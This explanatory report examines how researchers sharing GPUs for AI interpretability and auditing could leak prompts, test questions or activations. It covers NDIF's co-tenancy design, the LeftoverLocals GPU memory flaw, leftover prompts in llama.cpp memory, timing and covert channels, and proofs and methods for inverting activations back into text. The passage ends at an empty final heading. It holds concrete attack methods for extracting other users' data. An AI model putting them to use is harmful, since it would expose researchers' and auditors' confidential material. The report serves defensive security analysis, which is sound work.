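# Security risks of sharing GPU infrastructure for research on sensitive AI models

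## How researchers share GPUs, and what could leak

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that carries out a very large number of simple calculations at the same time. Nearly all large AI models run on GPUs. The chips are expensive and the largest models need several at once, so universities, companies and public research services share them among many people. Some of these people study how a model reaches its answers, and others are auditors, who test a model for dangerous or unlawful behaviour. Both may handle material that they or the model's developer want to keep private, such as unpublished test questions or measurements from inside a model that the public cannot download.

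The concern here is the co-located user, someone whose work runs on the same service, GPU or physical server as another person's. This user has a legitimate account, so they don't need to break in. What they could learn about another user depends on what the machine holds and how much of it the two users share.

### What a GPU does when a model answers

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers set during training. The operator must load them into the GPU's own memory before the model can answer requests. For each request, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the list through a stack of layers. Each layer recalculates the list, partly using the tokens that came before. After the last layer, the model has a score for every possible next token, and the software picks one.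 The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations.

To draw on an earlier token, a layer needs two more lists for it: a key, which determines how relevant that token is to the current one, and a value, which carries what the token contributes. Keys and values do not change once the model has computed them, so the software stores them in a "KV cache". *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) describes two phases of work. In "prefill", the model processes the whole prompt in parallel and fills the cache. In "decode", it writes the answer one token at a time, reading the entire cache at every step and adding one entry.

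Operators like to run many requests together because the GPU can then read the weights once for the whole batch. Each request still has its own cache, as Singh notes. A busy GPU therefore holds one copy of the model (or one slice of it) and the separate caches of everyone whose request is in progress.

### Why research needs more than a chat service

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of access to a model. Black-box access lets an evaluator send text and receive text back, as in a chat service. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities behind each word or some of the activations. White-box access provides all the activations, gradients (measures of how the result would change if the model's numbers changed slightly) and the freedom to retrain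 the model towards a goal of the evaluator's choosing. The paper argues for deeper access because evaluators can try only a small fraction of the possible prompts, so an evaluator who sees only answers may miss a dangerous ability that is visible in the internals.

How much the extra access helps depends on the task. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied how much of the target model each could see. For estimating whether a classifier treats two groups differently, more queries and more computing power helped more than access did. Access was decisive for catching a developer who swaps in the model's response to a different input. In a test on lies told by four large language models, adding one layer of activations was crucial. So an auditor looking for deception probably has a reason to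 put activations on a shared machine, but one checking only for fairness may not.

Few outsiders can look inside the leading companies' models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes grey-box and white-box access as "currently highly limited", and Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, point out that commercial interfaces do not expose activations or gradients. Researchers turn to models with downloadable weights instead, but the hardware for large models is expensive. Running a model with 530 billion weights takes about a terabyte of GPU memory. Of the papers on model internals that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues surveyed from February 2023 onward, 60.6% still studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Sharing hardware is the obvious remedy, and their National Deep Inference Fabric does this by letting many researchers look inside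 one loaded copy of a model.

### One prompt in numbers

Llama 3.1 70B, a model from Meta with 70 billion weights, makes a convenient example. At 16-bit precision every number takes two bytes. The weights alone come to 140 GB, too much for a GPU with 80 GB of memory, so the operator has to split the model across at least two. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the design as 80 layers, a list of 8,192 numbers for each token, and eight "heads" per layer that each store a key and a value. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, according to *Parallelization Strategies for Dense LLM Deployment* (2026). For one token, then:

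- KV cache: 2 (key and value) × 80 layers × 8 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 327,680 bytes, or about 320 KB
- Layer outputs: 80 layers × 8,192 numbers × 2 bytes = 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB

A 1,000-token prompt is about 4,000 characters of English, or 4 KB. Processing it produces 0.33 GB of KV cache, roughly 80,000 times the size of the text, and 1.3 GB of layer outputs. A researcher who saved every layer's output for a hundred such prompts would have to store 131 GB, nearly the size of the model. The cache and layer outputs don't contain the text itself, but the text is protected only if nobody can reconstruct it from them.

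During the request, the KV cache sits in GPU memory, spread over the GPUs that hold the model. According to Singh, serving software commonly manages it in blocks of 16 tokens, so the example prompt fills 62 blocks of about 5 MB each and half of another. The layer outputs normally exist only briefly, because the software soon reuses their memory after the next layer has read them. They last longer if a researcher asks to save them. In the design of Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, saved results go from the GPUs to a storage server, and the researcher's computer fetches them from there.

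The KV cache often remains after a request finishes, because of prompt caching. If a later request begins with the same text, the service can reuse the stored keys and values and skip that part of the prefill. *Automatic Prefix Caching* describes how vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, keeps a finished request's blocks until no free ones remain, then discards the least recently used. On a server with little traffic, the blocks could remain for a long time. OpenAI sets a minimum lifetime of 30 minutes for cached prompts on its newer models, or 12 hours for customers who pay a higher rate, and may hold the keys and values in encrypted form in storage local to the GPU. Singh also describes systems that move caches out of GPU memory into the server's main memory or onto disk. Anyone who wants to know when a prompt is gone has to ask about each of these places.

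### Degrees of sharing

Users share a GPU most closely through a shared inference service, which keeps a model loaded and runs many users' requests on it. In the ordinary commercial version, users all send requests to the same program rather than running their own programs on the GPU. That program keeps their caches in one pool of memory, and only its bookkeeping separates one user's cache blocks from another's.

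With time-slicing, several programs take short turns on one GPU, each with its own model or experiment. NVIDIA's *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes*, a guide for users of a common system that assigns programs to machines, explains that every process gets an equal share of time, but that memory and faults are not isolated between processes. Google Cloud's *About GPU sharing strategies in GKE* says that time-slicing does isolate address spaces and errors, at the software level. Both can be right about memory, because a program ordinarily cannot read another program's addresses, yet no program has a fixed portion of memory reserved for it. In an example from CERN (2024), the European particle physics laboratory, one of three jobs on a time-sliced GPU took all the memory, so the other two could not get what they needed. The two companies disagree about faults, and a cautious user would follow NVIDIA,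 which makes the GPUs, and assume that faults are not isolated.

Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) is an NVIDIA feature that divides one GPU into as many as seven instances. Each instance has its own computing units and, according to NVIDIA, its own path through the memory system, including cache banks and memory controllers. NVIDIA presents this mainly as a way to keep performance steady. Under time-slicing, heavy work by one user slows the rest, which NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* calls the "noisy neighbor" effect. Steady performance also matters for secrecy, because a user who can measure a slowdown learns something about whoever caused it. However, *PAGE404* (2026), a paper on breaking GPU isolation, cites studies from 2023 and 2026 that challenge MIG's isolation in particular. In practice, MIG suits small models, since half of an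 80 GB GPU cannot hold 140 GB of weights.

Users of large models more often get whole GPUs. Two people with separate GPUs in one server still share the rest of the computer, including its main memory and the circuits that control access to it. People on separate servers in one cluster share less, mainly the network, the storage and the system that schedules jobs. University computing centres commonly allocate whole machines or virtual machines. Two virtual machines can run on the same physical server, so their users may still share hardware. The drawback of separating researchers in these ways is that each has to load and manage their own copy of the model.

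### Three routes for a leak

Residual data stays in memory after the program or request that used it has finished. When software releases memory, it may only mark the space as available, leaving the old contents there until something erases or overwrites them. A shared inference service continually reuses the same blocks of memory for different users' requests. Whether the next user could read the leftover data depends on the serving program, the GPU's driver, and whether users can run their own code.

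A side channel reveals information about a computation through its effects, such as its timing, without anyone reading the data. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, demonstrated one between two GPUs in the same server. A user on one GPU, accessing only their own memory, could estimate the length of the answer a model was writing on the other GPU. If the model's refusals were short and its answers long, the user could also tell whether it had refused. The attack worked when the model moved data to main memory in a sustained flow, but the researchers could not reliably detect any leak from a production serving system with bursty traffic.

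Prompt caching creates another kind of side channel. A request that reuses a stored prefix costs less and gets a faster response, which hints that someone recently sent the same text. Partly for this reason, OpenAI advises customers to keep separate cache keys for their own users, and vLLM has an optional setting that restricts reuse to requests carrying the same secret value. A side channel becomes a covert channel when two programs cooperate to pass data through it. The worry is that a malicious program inside a supposedly sealed job could use one to send data out.

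Ordinary coding mistakes can also leak data. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways for one user's material to reach another. Software may file two users' cache entries under the same label, attach an old session's text to a new one, or mishandle a shared pool of memory. The paper lists possible faults and does not count actual incidents. Such a fault can expose the text itself without any attacker, while a timing measurement may reveal only a length or a yes-or-no answer. These routes can overlap, since an old session's text is also residual data, but they need different remedies. Erasing memory promptly does not prevent timing leaks, and placing users on separate hardware does not fix a faulty label in the software that serves them both.

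### What is worth protecting, and for whom

For auditors, the most damaging leak would be their test questions. A developer who knew the questions could prepare the model for them, and Goyal and colleagues review work showing that the audited party can manipulate an audit. If the audit runs on the developer's own hardware, the auditor needs to hide the questions from the operator rather than from other users. Trusted execution environments are meant to do this by isolating part of the hardware so that the operator cannot read it. Some questions are also hazardous in themselves, such as those about specific pathogens.

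A researcher's queries reveal what the researcher suspects. In one demonstration, Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues change three neurons in one layer of a small Llama model to reverse the meaning of its output, and anyone who saw that request would learn the whole idea. The researcher would mostly lose credit for being first, so this is the mildest loss discussed here, unless the hypothesis concerns a way around a model's safeguards.

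If a model's weights are public, anyone can recompute its activations from the prompt, so the prompt is the only secret that leaked activations can reveal. Activations from a confidential model can also reveal information about the model itself. Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients makes a model easier to reverse-engineer, possibly to the point of recovering some of its weights.

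System prompts are the standing instructions that come before a user's text. They belong to whoever runs the application, or to the researcher who wrote a test scenario, and can contain safety rules or business logic. Prompt caching stores this kind of text because every request begins with the same words.

The developer's weights are the most valuable item on the machine but, at 140 GB in the example, also by far the hardest to copy out. Song and colleagues sent 20 bits per second between two cooperating programs. At that rate, the weights of Llama 3.1 70B would take almost 1,800 years to copy, while the text of the 1,000-token prompt would take less than half an hour. Slow channels therefore threaten prompts and test questions much more than weights. Weights are more likely to leak through a misconfigured storage server or a dishonest insider.

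## What shared research services say about keeping users apart

The main example of a shared research service is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF). According to NDIF, a team at Northeastern University develops it with a grant from the US National Science Foundation, and it runs on Delta, a computing cluster at the University of Illinois. Researchers write their experiments with NNsight, a free software library from the same team.

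The evidence on how NDIF keeps its users apart comes from its builders, in a conference paper, a memo, web pages and software documentation. These documents are good evidence of what the builders intended and which risks they considered, but much weaker evidence that the separation works, since a designer can describe a safeguard accurately and still make a mistake in building it.

Someone using NDIF most likely shares its hardware with other academics. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, accounts are open to educational and research users who have a US affiliation or collaborator. Many of them use the same loaded models at once, on H200 and A40 GPUs, for tasks that may last only a fraction of a second. Academics are probably less likely than anonymous commercial cloud customers to attack a service, but they are also the people most likely to care about a colleague's unpublished idea.

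NDIF's *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models. Anyone can download their weights, so NDIF does not need to keep them secret. A leak could still expose users' prompts, experiment code and saved results.

### From the researcher's code to the model and back

NNsight extends PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks. A researcher opens a block of code, gives it a prompt, and writes what should happen while the model runs, such as saving the output of one layer or changing a few neurons in another. In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in 2025, NNsight records these operations in what the paper calls an intervention graph before anything runs.

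The paper treats the model itself as a graph C = (V, A, E). V is the set of values the model computes, A is the set of operations, and E is the set of arrows that show which value goes into which operation and comes out of it. An experiment is a smaller graph C′ with its own values V′ and operations A′, plus two sets of connections to the model:

- Getters, G ⊆ V × A′, carry a value from the model into one of the experiment's operations.
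- Setters, S ⊆ V′ × A, carry a value from the experiment back into one of the model's operations.

An experiment uses a getter to read an activation and a setter to change what the model does next. The combined graph must not contain a loop, so an experiment cannot feed a value from a late layer into an earlier layer in the same pass. This rule ensures that the calculation can run, but it doesn't keep users apart.

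If the researcher asks for remote execution, the request travels as follows:

1. NNsight writes the graph out as structured text and sends it to NDIF's frontend server.
2. The frontend passes it to the first of the processes that hold the requested model. A very large model, such as Llama 3.1 405B, is spread over many of these processes, called shards.
3. The first shard forwards the whole request to all the others. Each shard runs the experiment on its own slice of the weights.
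4. The first shard gathers the results and sends them to a storage server in the frontend, where the researcher's computer collects them.

Each shard has only part of the model but receives the complete experiment, so a query to a larger model ends up in more places. The query may also cross between institutions. According to the paper's acknowledgements, the Illinois centre provided computing infrastructure and the New England Research Cloud hosted the web frontend. The paper's description of the route omits who administers the storage server and how long it keeps results, which a researcher with confidential test questions would want to know.

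It is also unclear whether two users' requests run at the same time. An unofficial copy of NDIF's *NNsight AI Agent Guide*, a manual for AI coding assistants, lists waiting in the model's queue as one stage of a remote request. If requests ran one after another, two users' activations would never be live on the GPU together, and the main worry would be data left over from earlier requests. However, NDIF's own page describes users as "sharing preloaded models simultaneously". This suggests that requests overlap, although it could mean only that the model stays loaded for everyone.

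### What "safe co-tenancy" covers

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues use "co-tenancy" to mean running several users' experiments on one copy of a model. They list three measures that make it safe.

NNsight merges each experiment with the model in a way that keeps one user's changes out of another's work. If someone switches off a layer, the change affects only their own run, and the model's original graph stays the same. Without this separation, a researcher could get a wrong result because another user had edited the model.

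Users also work with a copy of the shared parameters (the weights) and cannot alter the originals. A full copy of Llama 3.1 405B at 16-bit precision would take 810 GB, so presumably the service copies only the parts that an experiment uses, but the paper doesn't discuss this. Copying protects the weights against damage but does not hide them, because the copy contains the same numbers. This is fine for a model that anyone can download.

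Finally, users can only reach models that the provider has authorised them to use. To submit a request, NNsight has to download a "meta" version of the model, which contains its structure but not its weights, from Hugging Face, a website that distributes models. The provider controls access there.

Security engineers distinguish integrity, which means that nobody can tamper with your work, from confidentiality, which means that nobody can read it. The merging mechanism and the parameter copy are integrity measures. Authorisation concerns the model provider's confidentiality because it controls who may use a model. Two people who share a model on NDIF have both passed that check. None of the three measures deals directly with a user who wants to read another user's prompt or activations.

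Such a user might still fail, because the graph format itself probably offers some protection, though the paper does not list it as a safeguard. A getter can only point to a value that the model computes, so a user has no obvious way to write an experiment that reads a file or another program's memory. If the service runs several users' prompts through the model in one batch, the software must also give each experiment only its own part of the batch. The paper's case for sharing seems to rest more on the limits of the graph format than on the listed measures, judging by its comparison with an older system at Anthropic.

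### Garçon and Petals

Garçon is an internal tool that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, built for inspecting large models on a remote cluster. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues write that researchers attach their own code to the model, and Garçon runs whatever they supply. They call co-tenancy unsafe under these conditions and give this as the reason each Garçon user needs a separate instance of the model. The reasoning is sound, because arbitrary code can read or change anything else in the same process unless something stops it. Users got separate instances even though they were presumably all colleagues.

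Giving each researcher a separate instance is expensive. Ten researchers each running their own instance of Llama 3.1 70B would need at least 20 GPUs of 80 GB, while a shared instance could run on two, plus some extra memory for everyone's requests. Loading separate instances also takes time. On the team's own hardware, NNsight took about 6 seconds to load Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, and about a third of a second to run a standard experiment on it. A researcher who reloaded the model for every short experiment would spend nearly all their time waiting for it to load.

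Petals is a peer-to-peer system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers, and a request passes from one volunteer's machine to the next. Researchers' custom code stays on their own computers. When a researcher wants to change something in the middle of the model, their computer receives the activations at that layer, edits them and sends them back. Nobody has to run a stranger's code, so Petals avoids the risk that made sharing a model unsafe in Garçon.

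For confidentiality, though, Petals may well be worse. The researcher keeps the code private but sends numbers derived from the prompt to volunteers' machines. On NDIF, the prompt, the code and the activations all go to one operator, and only the saved results come back. A researcher who worries about revealing the hypothesis might prefer Petals, while one with secret test questions would be better off with a single known operator. In either case, it remains unclear what other users could find out.

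### From a fixed graph to ordinary Python

NNsight no longer works quite as the 2025 paper describes. The clearest description of the early design is in *NNsight and pytorch and large model remote inference*, a post by the NNsight team on a forum for PyTorch developers. The researcher's code ran on "fake tensors", which have the shape of real data but no contents. This produced a plan of the calculation, which went to the server. According to the paper, NNsight could record 217 basic PyTorch operations, along with ready-made and custom network components.

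A plan like this helps security because the server can check the list of operations before running anything and refuse any it does not recognise. The service can therefore limit users to known operations instead of letting them run arbitrary code.

The current version lets users write more freely. NDIF's *nnsight*, the project's page for version 0.8.4 of November 2026, tells users to "write ordinary Python against any internal value", and the same code can run on a laptop or on NDIF. According to the unofficial copy of the guide, NNsight extracts the user's block of code, compiles it and runs it in a separate thread, a strand of execution inside the same program. When the code asks for a value that the model has not computed yet, the thread waits until the value is ready, and the code then gets the real numbers rather than a stand-in.

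This is much more convenient for research, because a user can write an ordinary "if" statement that depends on an actual activation, or print a value halfway through and get the printed text back from NDIF. The guide lists these "if" statements as a feature of version 0.5 and later. An unofficial copy of NDIF's *Releases* (2026) dates version 0.5.6 to September 2025, so the change came no later than the year of the paper.

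But running users' own Python is also what made sharing unsafe in Garçon, according to the paper, so the current NDIF needs some protection beyond the graph. An unofficial copy of the project's technical guide from January 2026 has a section called "Python Module Whitelist" in its chapter on remote execution. Modules are packages of ready-made Python code, for example for doing arithmetic or opening files, and a whitelist would restrict users to approved ones. The heading suggests that the team saw the problem and responded to it, but it doesn't show which modules users may load or how well the restriction holds.

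Services that run strangers' code commonly add a second barrier in case the first fails, such as a separate process with very few permissions. NDIF may have one, but its web pages on hardware and accounts don't describe one, and the project's page for the current version doesn't cover permitted modules or isolation between users. A researcher with sensitive material should ask the team about the version that is running now, because the 2025 paper's argument applies to a design that the project has since changed.

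### What the team tested

The experiments in the 2025 paper measure speed. Most use activation patching, a standard method in which a researcher replaces an activation from one run of the model with the matching one from another run to see how the answer changes. Each test uses a batch of 32 example sentences.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues first compared NNsight with three similar libraries on GPUs that nobody else was using. They found little difference, except that one library took about three times as long to load a model. They then compared a private machine with NDIF, using a family of models with 125 million to 66 billion weights. Loading time grew almost in proportion to model size on the private machine, but was negligible on NDIF because the model was already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay, and NDIF was faster for models with 3 billion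 weights or more.

To compare NDIF with Petals, the researchers ran private instances of both on a server with a single GPU. The two produced ordinary answers at about the same speed, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because Petals had to send activations back and forth over the network.

These results support the paper's claim that sharing saves time and money, but they don't show whether users are isolated from each other. The Petals comparison couldn't have shown this because it ran on private instances. Testing isolation would require at least two accounts on the same service and a deliberate attempt to learn one user's data from the other's account. The paper's evaluation doesn't include such a test, and NDIF doesn't mention one on its web pages, though someone may have done one privately or published it elsewhere. Until a result is available, "safe co-tenancy" is best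 read as a design goal supported by a plausible argument.

### Could a closed model run this way?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say a key limitation of their system is its lack of access to closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude. They consider it technically feasible for companies to offer the same kind of access to these models while keeping the weights secret, and they encourage companies to do so. That would give outside evaluators something close to white-box access.

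The fullest version of this idea is in *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024), a memo by NDIF's director, David Bau. He argues that a company that publishes its weights can never recall them, while a company that offers only a chat interface prevents independent researchers from finding problems inside the model. Hosting the model on a service like NDIF would let researchers study the internals without having a copy. To protect the owner, Bau proposes contracts that forbid extracting the weights, hosts that do not compete with the companies involved, and a limit on how much data can leave the service. With a low enough limit, stealing the weights would take the combined bandwidth of all users for many months or years, and an attentive host would notice. These were plans in 2024, and the memo reports no trial of them.

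Suppose such a limit were set so that copying a model with a trillion weights, which takes up 2 TB at 16-bit precision, took a full year. All users together could then download no more than about 63 KB per second. At that rate, the 1.3 GB of layer outputs from the earlier 1,000-token example would take almost six hours to download, even if nobody else was using the service. Bau answers that researchers can do their analysis inside NDIF and download only small results. This is reasonable for many experiments, but it also leaves more work on the shared machines for longer.

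The limit would not protect users' queries, since the text of the same prompt could be sent out in less than a tenth of a second. A neutral host would protect them better. Bau is thinking of application developers, who do not want to show their training data to a model developer that may compete with them. An auditor has a similar reason to keep test questions from the company under audit. However, both sides have to trust the host, and the memo does not discuss what one user of the host might learn about another.

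Some of NDIF's arrangements would also need rethinking for a closed model. Working on a copy of the parameters does not keep them secret. The "meta" version that NNsight downloads reveals the number and size of the model's layers, which some companies do not publish. A developer could avoid part of the problem by using NDIF's freely available server code to set up a private service for each auditor. Auditors would then not share a service with other users, but the developer would pay for a separate instance of the model each time, as Anthropic did with Garçon.

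## Tests that recover data from memory, and text from activations

A shared service uses the same memory for one researcher after another. The risk depends on whether data stays behind when a request ends and what someone who found it could learn from it. Researchers have tested both, mostly with smaller models and cheaper machines than a service like NDIF uses.

### Uncleared memory on the GPU

The best-known case is LeftoverLocals (CVE-2023-4969), a flaw that the security company Trail of Bits made public in January 2024. The name refers to "local memory", a small, fast store inside each of a GPU's compute units, where a program keeps numbers it will soon need again. The weights and the KV cache sit in the GPU's much larger main memory, but pieces of what the model is calculating pass through local memory.

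GPUs run a queue of short programs called kernels, and a language model typically needs at least one for each layer. Each kernel gets some local memory when it starts and releases it when it ends. On the GPUs with the flaw, nothing reliably erased that memory between kernels, so a kernel could read data left by another user's kernel. Operating systems normally prevent this in a computer's main memory by wiping each page before giving it to another program, but GPU makers had no such common rule. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* reports that the industry had no shared security specification for sensitive data on GPUs and no standard test for simple memory leaks.

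An attacker needed only an unprivileged account that could run programs on the same GPU. Putting each user's programs in a separate container, a common way to isolate software on one machine, did not stop the attack.

The size of the leak depended on the size of the GPU. The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a large desktop graphics card, has 84 compute units with 64 KB of local memory each, so a single kernel could leave behind about 5.5 MB. The test model had 7 billion weights and about 33 layers, so one query could leak roughly 33 × 5.5 MB, or 181 MB.

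Most of the recovered data consisted of fragments of weights and intermediate results. The useful part was a much smaller list of numbers, which the last layer receives just before the model picks its next word. In this model, the list took up about 4 KB and fitted entirely into local memory. Anyone who has that list and a copy of the model's weights can redo the final step and find the word. Trail of Bits used this method to follow another user's chat, and reconstructed the model's answers with a few missing, repeated or wrong words.

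The team made the demonstration easier by replacing one calculation routine in llama.cpp, the open-source program that ran the model, with a version that made fuller use of local memory. They say that a more complicated method would have worked without the change. Sorensen and Khlaaf (2024), in *LeftoverLocals*, an archived version of the disclosure, add that the victim must be using an open model that the attacker can obtain. The team gave no error rate. The leak is beyond doubt, but it is hard to say how well the eavesdropping would work on a busy server with a different model.

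### Which GPUs leaked, and what the makers did

Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers and found the leak on products from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm. Google then found it on some GPUs from Imagination. NVIDIA and Arm said their devices did not have the flaw, and Trail of Bits saw no sign of it on the Intel hardware it tested. Academic researchers had found similar leaks on NVIDIA GPUs years earlier, which may be why NVIDIA's products passed these tests.

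NDIF lists only NVIDIA GPUs, so this flaw should not affect it. A customer who can only send prompts to a shared inference service could not have exploited the flaw either, because the attack required running a program on the GPU. The people at risk were those who ran their own jobs on a shared AMD machine. Trail of Bits observed the leak on Linux servers with several users. It thought large cloud companies were probably safe because they tend to give each customer a whole GPU or a fixed part of one, but it had no conclusive evidence about them. CERT/CC, which coordinated the disclosure, reports the researchers' view that machine learning software in data centres may also be exposed.

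Apple said its A17 and M3 chips contained fixes, but an M2 laptop still leaked data when the team retested it in January 2024. Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices, and Imagination fixed its driver in December 2023.

AMD took longer to release a fix. Its bulletin *GPU Memory Leaks*, last revised in July 2025, describes a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU at the same time and clears its registers between them. AMD began releasing the mode in May 2024. For the MI300X, a data-centre GPU used for large models, it comes with version 6.2.4 of AMD's software for jobs that share one machine, and with a separate driver update for virtual machines. The mode is off unless an administrator turns it on, and AMD expects it to slow down machines where several programs would otherwise run together. The hosts that most need the protection, those that share GPUs most heavily,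 would therefore also slow down the most. In July 2024, Ubuntu's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024) still listed the relevant firmware package as "Vulnerable, fix deferred" in all seven versions of the operating system it covered.

An up-to-date driver therefore does not by itself show that a shared AMD machine is safe. A researcher has to ask whether the host has switched the mode on. The timing of the wipe also matters. One existing AMD GPU driver already wiped local memory, but it used a separate kernel, and another user's kernel could run before the wipe. Trail of Bits concluded that the calculation and the wipe have to happen as a single uninterruptible step.

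### Prompts left in the server's main memory

Before a prompt reaches the GPU, ordinary software on the server receives it, unpacks it and converts it into tokens. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama, September 2026) examines what this software leaves behind. It covers programs that people use to run models on their own computers, mainly llama.cpp.

The researchers put a unique random code in each prompt, waited for the model to answer, and then searched the server program's memory for the code. A random code of that length almost never occurs by chance, so every match had to come from that prompt. After one answer, they found 13 or 14 readable copies of the prompt.

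They then had twelve users, or "tenants", send prompts to the same running program one after another, and searched its memory once at the end. Prompts from 11 of the 12 were still there, in 110 copies totaling about 10.8 MB. Later requests therefore did not reliably overwrite earlier ones, though with only twelve users the exact share whose prompts remain is uncertain (95% confidence interval: 65% to 98%).

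The researchers traced the copies with a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. Decoding the web request, reading its fields, and inserting the prompt into the model's chat format each made a separate copy of the text. When text outgrew its space, the program moved it to a larger one and left the old version behind. When the program no longer needed a copy, it released the memory without erasing it, so the old text was still there while the memory allocator, which manages free space, kept that memory for later use.

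Ibrahim and colleagues changed llama.cpp to wipe the KV cache and several of the places where it kept prompts. The number of copies fell from 110 to 78 and the volume of text from 10.8 MB to about 3.4 MB, but prompts from 11 of the 12 users could still be recovered. Wiping the KV cache changed the average response time by less than 0.6%. The remaining problem was finding every copy, since one is enough to reveal the prompt.

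Using a GPU did not keep text out of the server's main memory either. The team ran Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, partly on a GPU and found nine matches in main memory after one request and sixteen after two more. In a separate check, the nine matches were still there after ten idle seconds. This makes sense because the main processor still handles the text when the GPU does the model's calculations. After shutting down the server program, the team found no matches in the memory it had used, but they did not check whether the physical memory chips still held the text.

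These memory tests assumed that the attacker's program runs under the same operating-system account as the model server. That is realistic on a personal computer, where the program might be a browser extension or a code editor's plugin. In a data centre, the server normally has its own account and other users can only send it requests, so they could not search its memory this way. The study used a modest workstation with 8 GB of GPU memory, and did not run the memory tests on vLLM or on a model that fitted entirely on the GPU.

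The cause, however, is ordinary software behaviour. Larger serving programs also have to unpack requests and manage memory, so they may well leave similar copies, though someone would have to measure this to be sure. The operator could read those copies, and so could an intruder who took over the service's account. Occasionally a bug lets outsiders read memory too. OSV's *CVE-2026-7482* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes a bug in the serving program Ollama, before version 0.17.1, that let remote attackers read parts of the server's memory without logging in. On a server with such a bug, old prompts in memory are a danger even if nobody else has an account on the machine.

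Ibrahim and colleagues found two further places where prompts survived. LM Studio, a desktop application for running models, wrote them to an ordinary log file by default, and the researchers could still read them days later. Changing one setting stopped this. The other case involved the kind of access a co-located user has. An optional feature in llama.cpp saves a conversation's state so that the user can continue it later. The server checked that a client had a valid key, but not that the client owned the saved conversation. One client loaded another's conversation in all 200 trials, and in 126 of them the model then repeated the other client's secret code in its answer, so the intruder did not have to interpret the saved state.

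### Why activations determine the text

Many of the leftovers on a GPU are activations or cached keys and values, which are stored as numbers rather than text. These numbers could still identify the prompt a researcher used, because different prompts almost never produce the same numbers in a decoder-only transformer, the usual type of language model. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*.

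"Injective" means that different inputs always give different outputs. Let s be a prompt, θ the model's weights, and r(s; θ) the list of numbers that the last layer produces at the prompt's last token. The theorem covers every pair of prompts up to the model's maximum length:

s ≠ s′ ⟹ r(s; θ) ≠ r(s′; θ), with probability one.

The probability refers to the random weights a model starts with before training. The proof takes two different prompts and considers the squared distance between their results, h(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖². Because the operations in a transformer are smooth in a strict mathematical sense, h is too. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of "measure zero", which a random choice has no chance of landing on. For any two prompts, at least one set of weights gives different results, so h is not zero everywhere, and random starting weights will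 give the two prompts different results. The last part of the proof shows that training cannot undo this, because a training step does not collapse a region of weights with positive volume into a set of measure zero.

The theorem assumes exact numbers, but a GPU rounds them, so the theorem cannot strictly hold for very long prompts. In Llama 3.1 70B, the last layer's list at one token has 8,192 numbers of 16 bits each, or 131,072 bits in total. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes 17 bits, so beyond roughly 7,700 tokens there are more possible prompts than possible lists, and some prompts must share a list. But nearly all of those prompts would be gibberish, and a researcher's real prompts are very unlikely to collide.

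The experiments support this. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations for 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no two the same. They counted a pair as a collision if its activations were less than 0.000001 apart, and the closest pair in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B was 0.62 apart. They also found no collisions in models whose weights they had rounded to 4 bits, including Llama 3.1 70B.

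A result can be unique to its input and still be hard to reverse. Cryptographic hash functions, for example, turn a file into a short code that is unique in practice, but nobody can work back from the code to the file. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026), a later study of GPT-2, describes text recovery as a problem with a single correct answer that is hard to compute efficiently.

The design of language models removes much of that difficulty, because the activations at a given token depend only on that token and the ones before it. Someone who has the activations at every position can therefore identify the prompt one token at a time. For a ten-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000, they would have to check at most 1.3 million possibilities, compared with about 10⁵¹ if they had to guess the whole prompt at once.

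Nikolaou and colleagues turned this into a working method. On GPT-2 Small, a model from 2019, they recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without an error, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. They also recovered every token of 50 ten-token prompts from 4-bit versions of two larger models, averaging just under two minutes per prompt for Mistral 7B and about nine minutes for Llama 3.1 8B. At the Llama rate, a 1,000-token prompt would take at least 15 hours on one GPU. That is slow, but someone who wants a particular set of test questions could afford it.

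The method needs the model's weights and one layer's activations at every position. In theory the last token's activations alone determine the prompt, but the team had no efficient way to recover it from them. Someone who found only one token's activations would therefore have a much harder time recovering the prompt than someone who found a researcher's saved file with the activations at every position.

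*LLMs in Cloud* (2026), a survey of how companies run language models, reports a test on much longer text. Researchers recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from a middle layer of Llama 3, with a score of 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens. Volunteers' computers in Petals also receive activations from the middle of a model, so keeping the first layers on a trusted machine would not hide the prompt from them.

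### Recovering prompts from the KV cache

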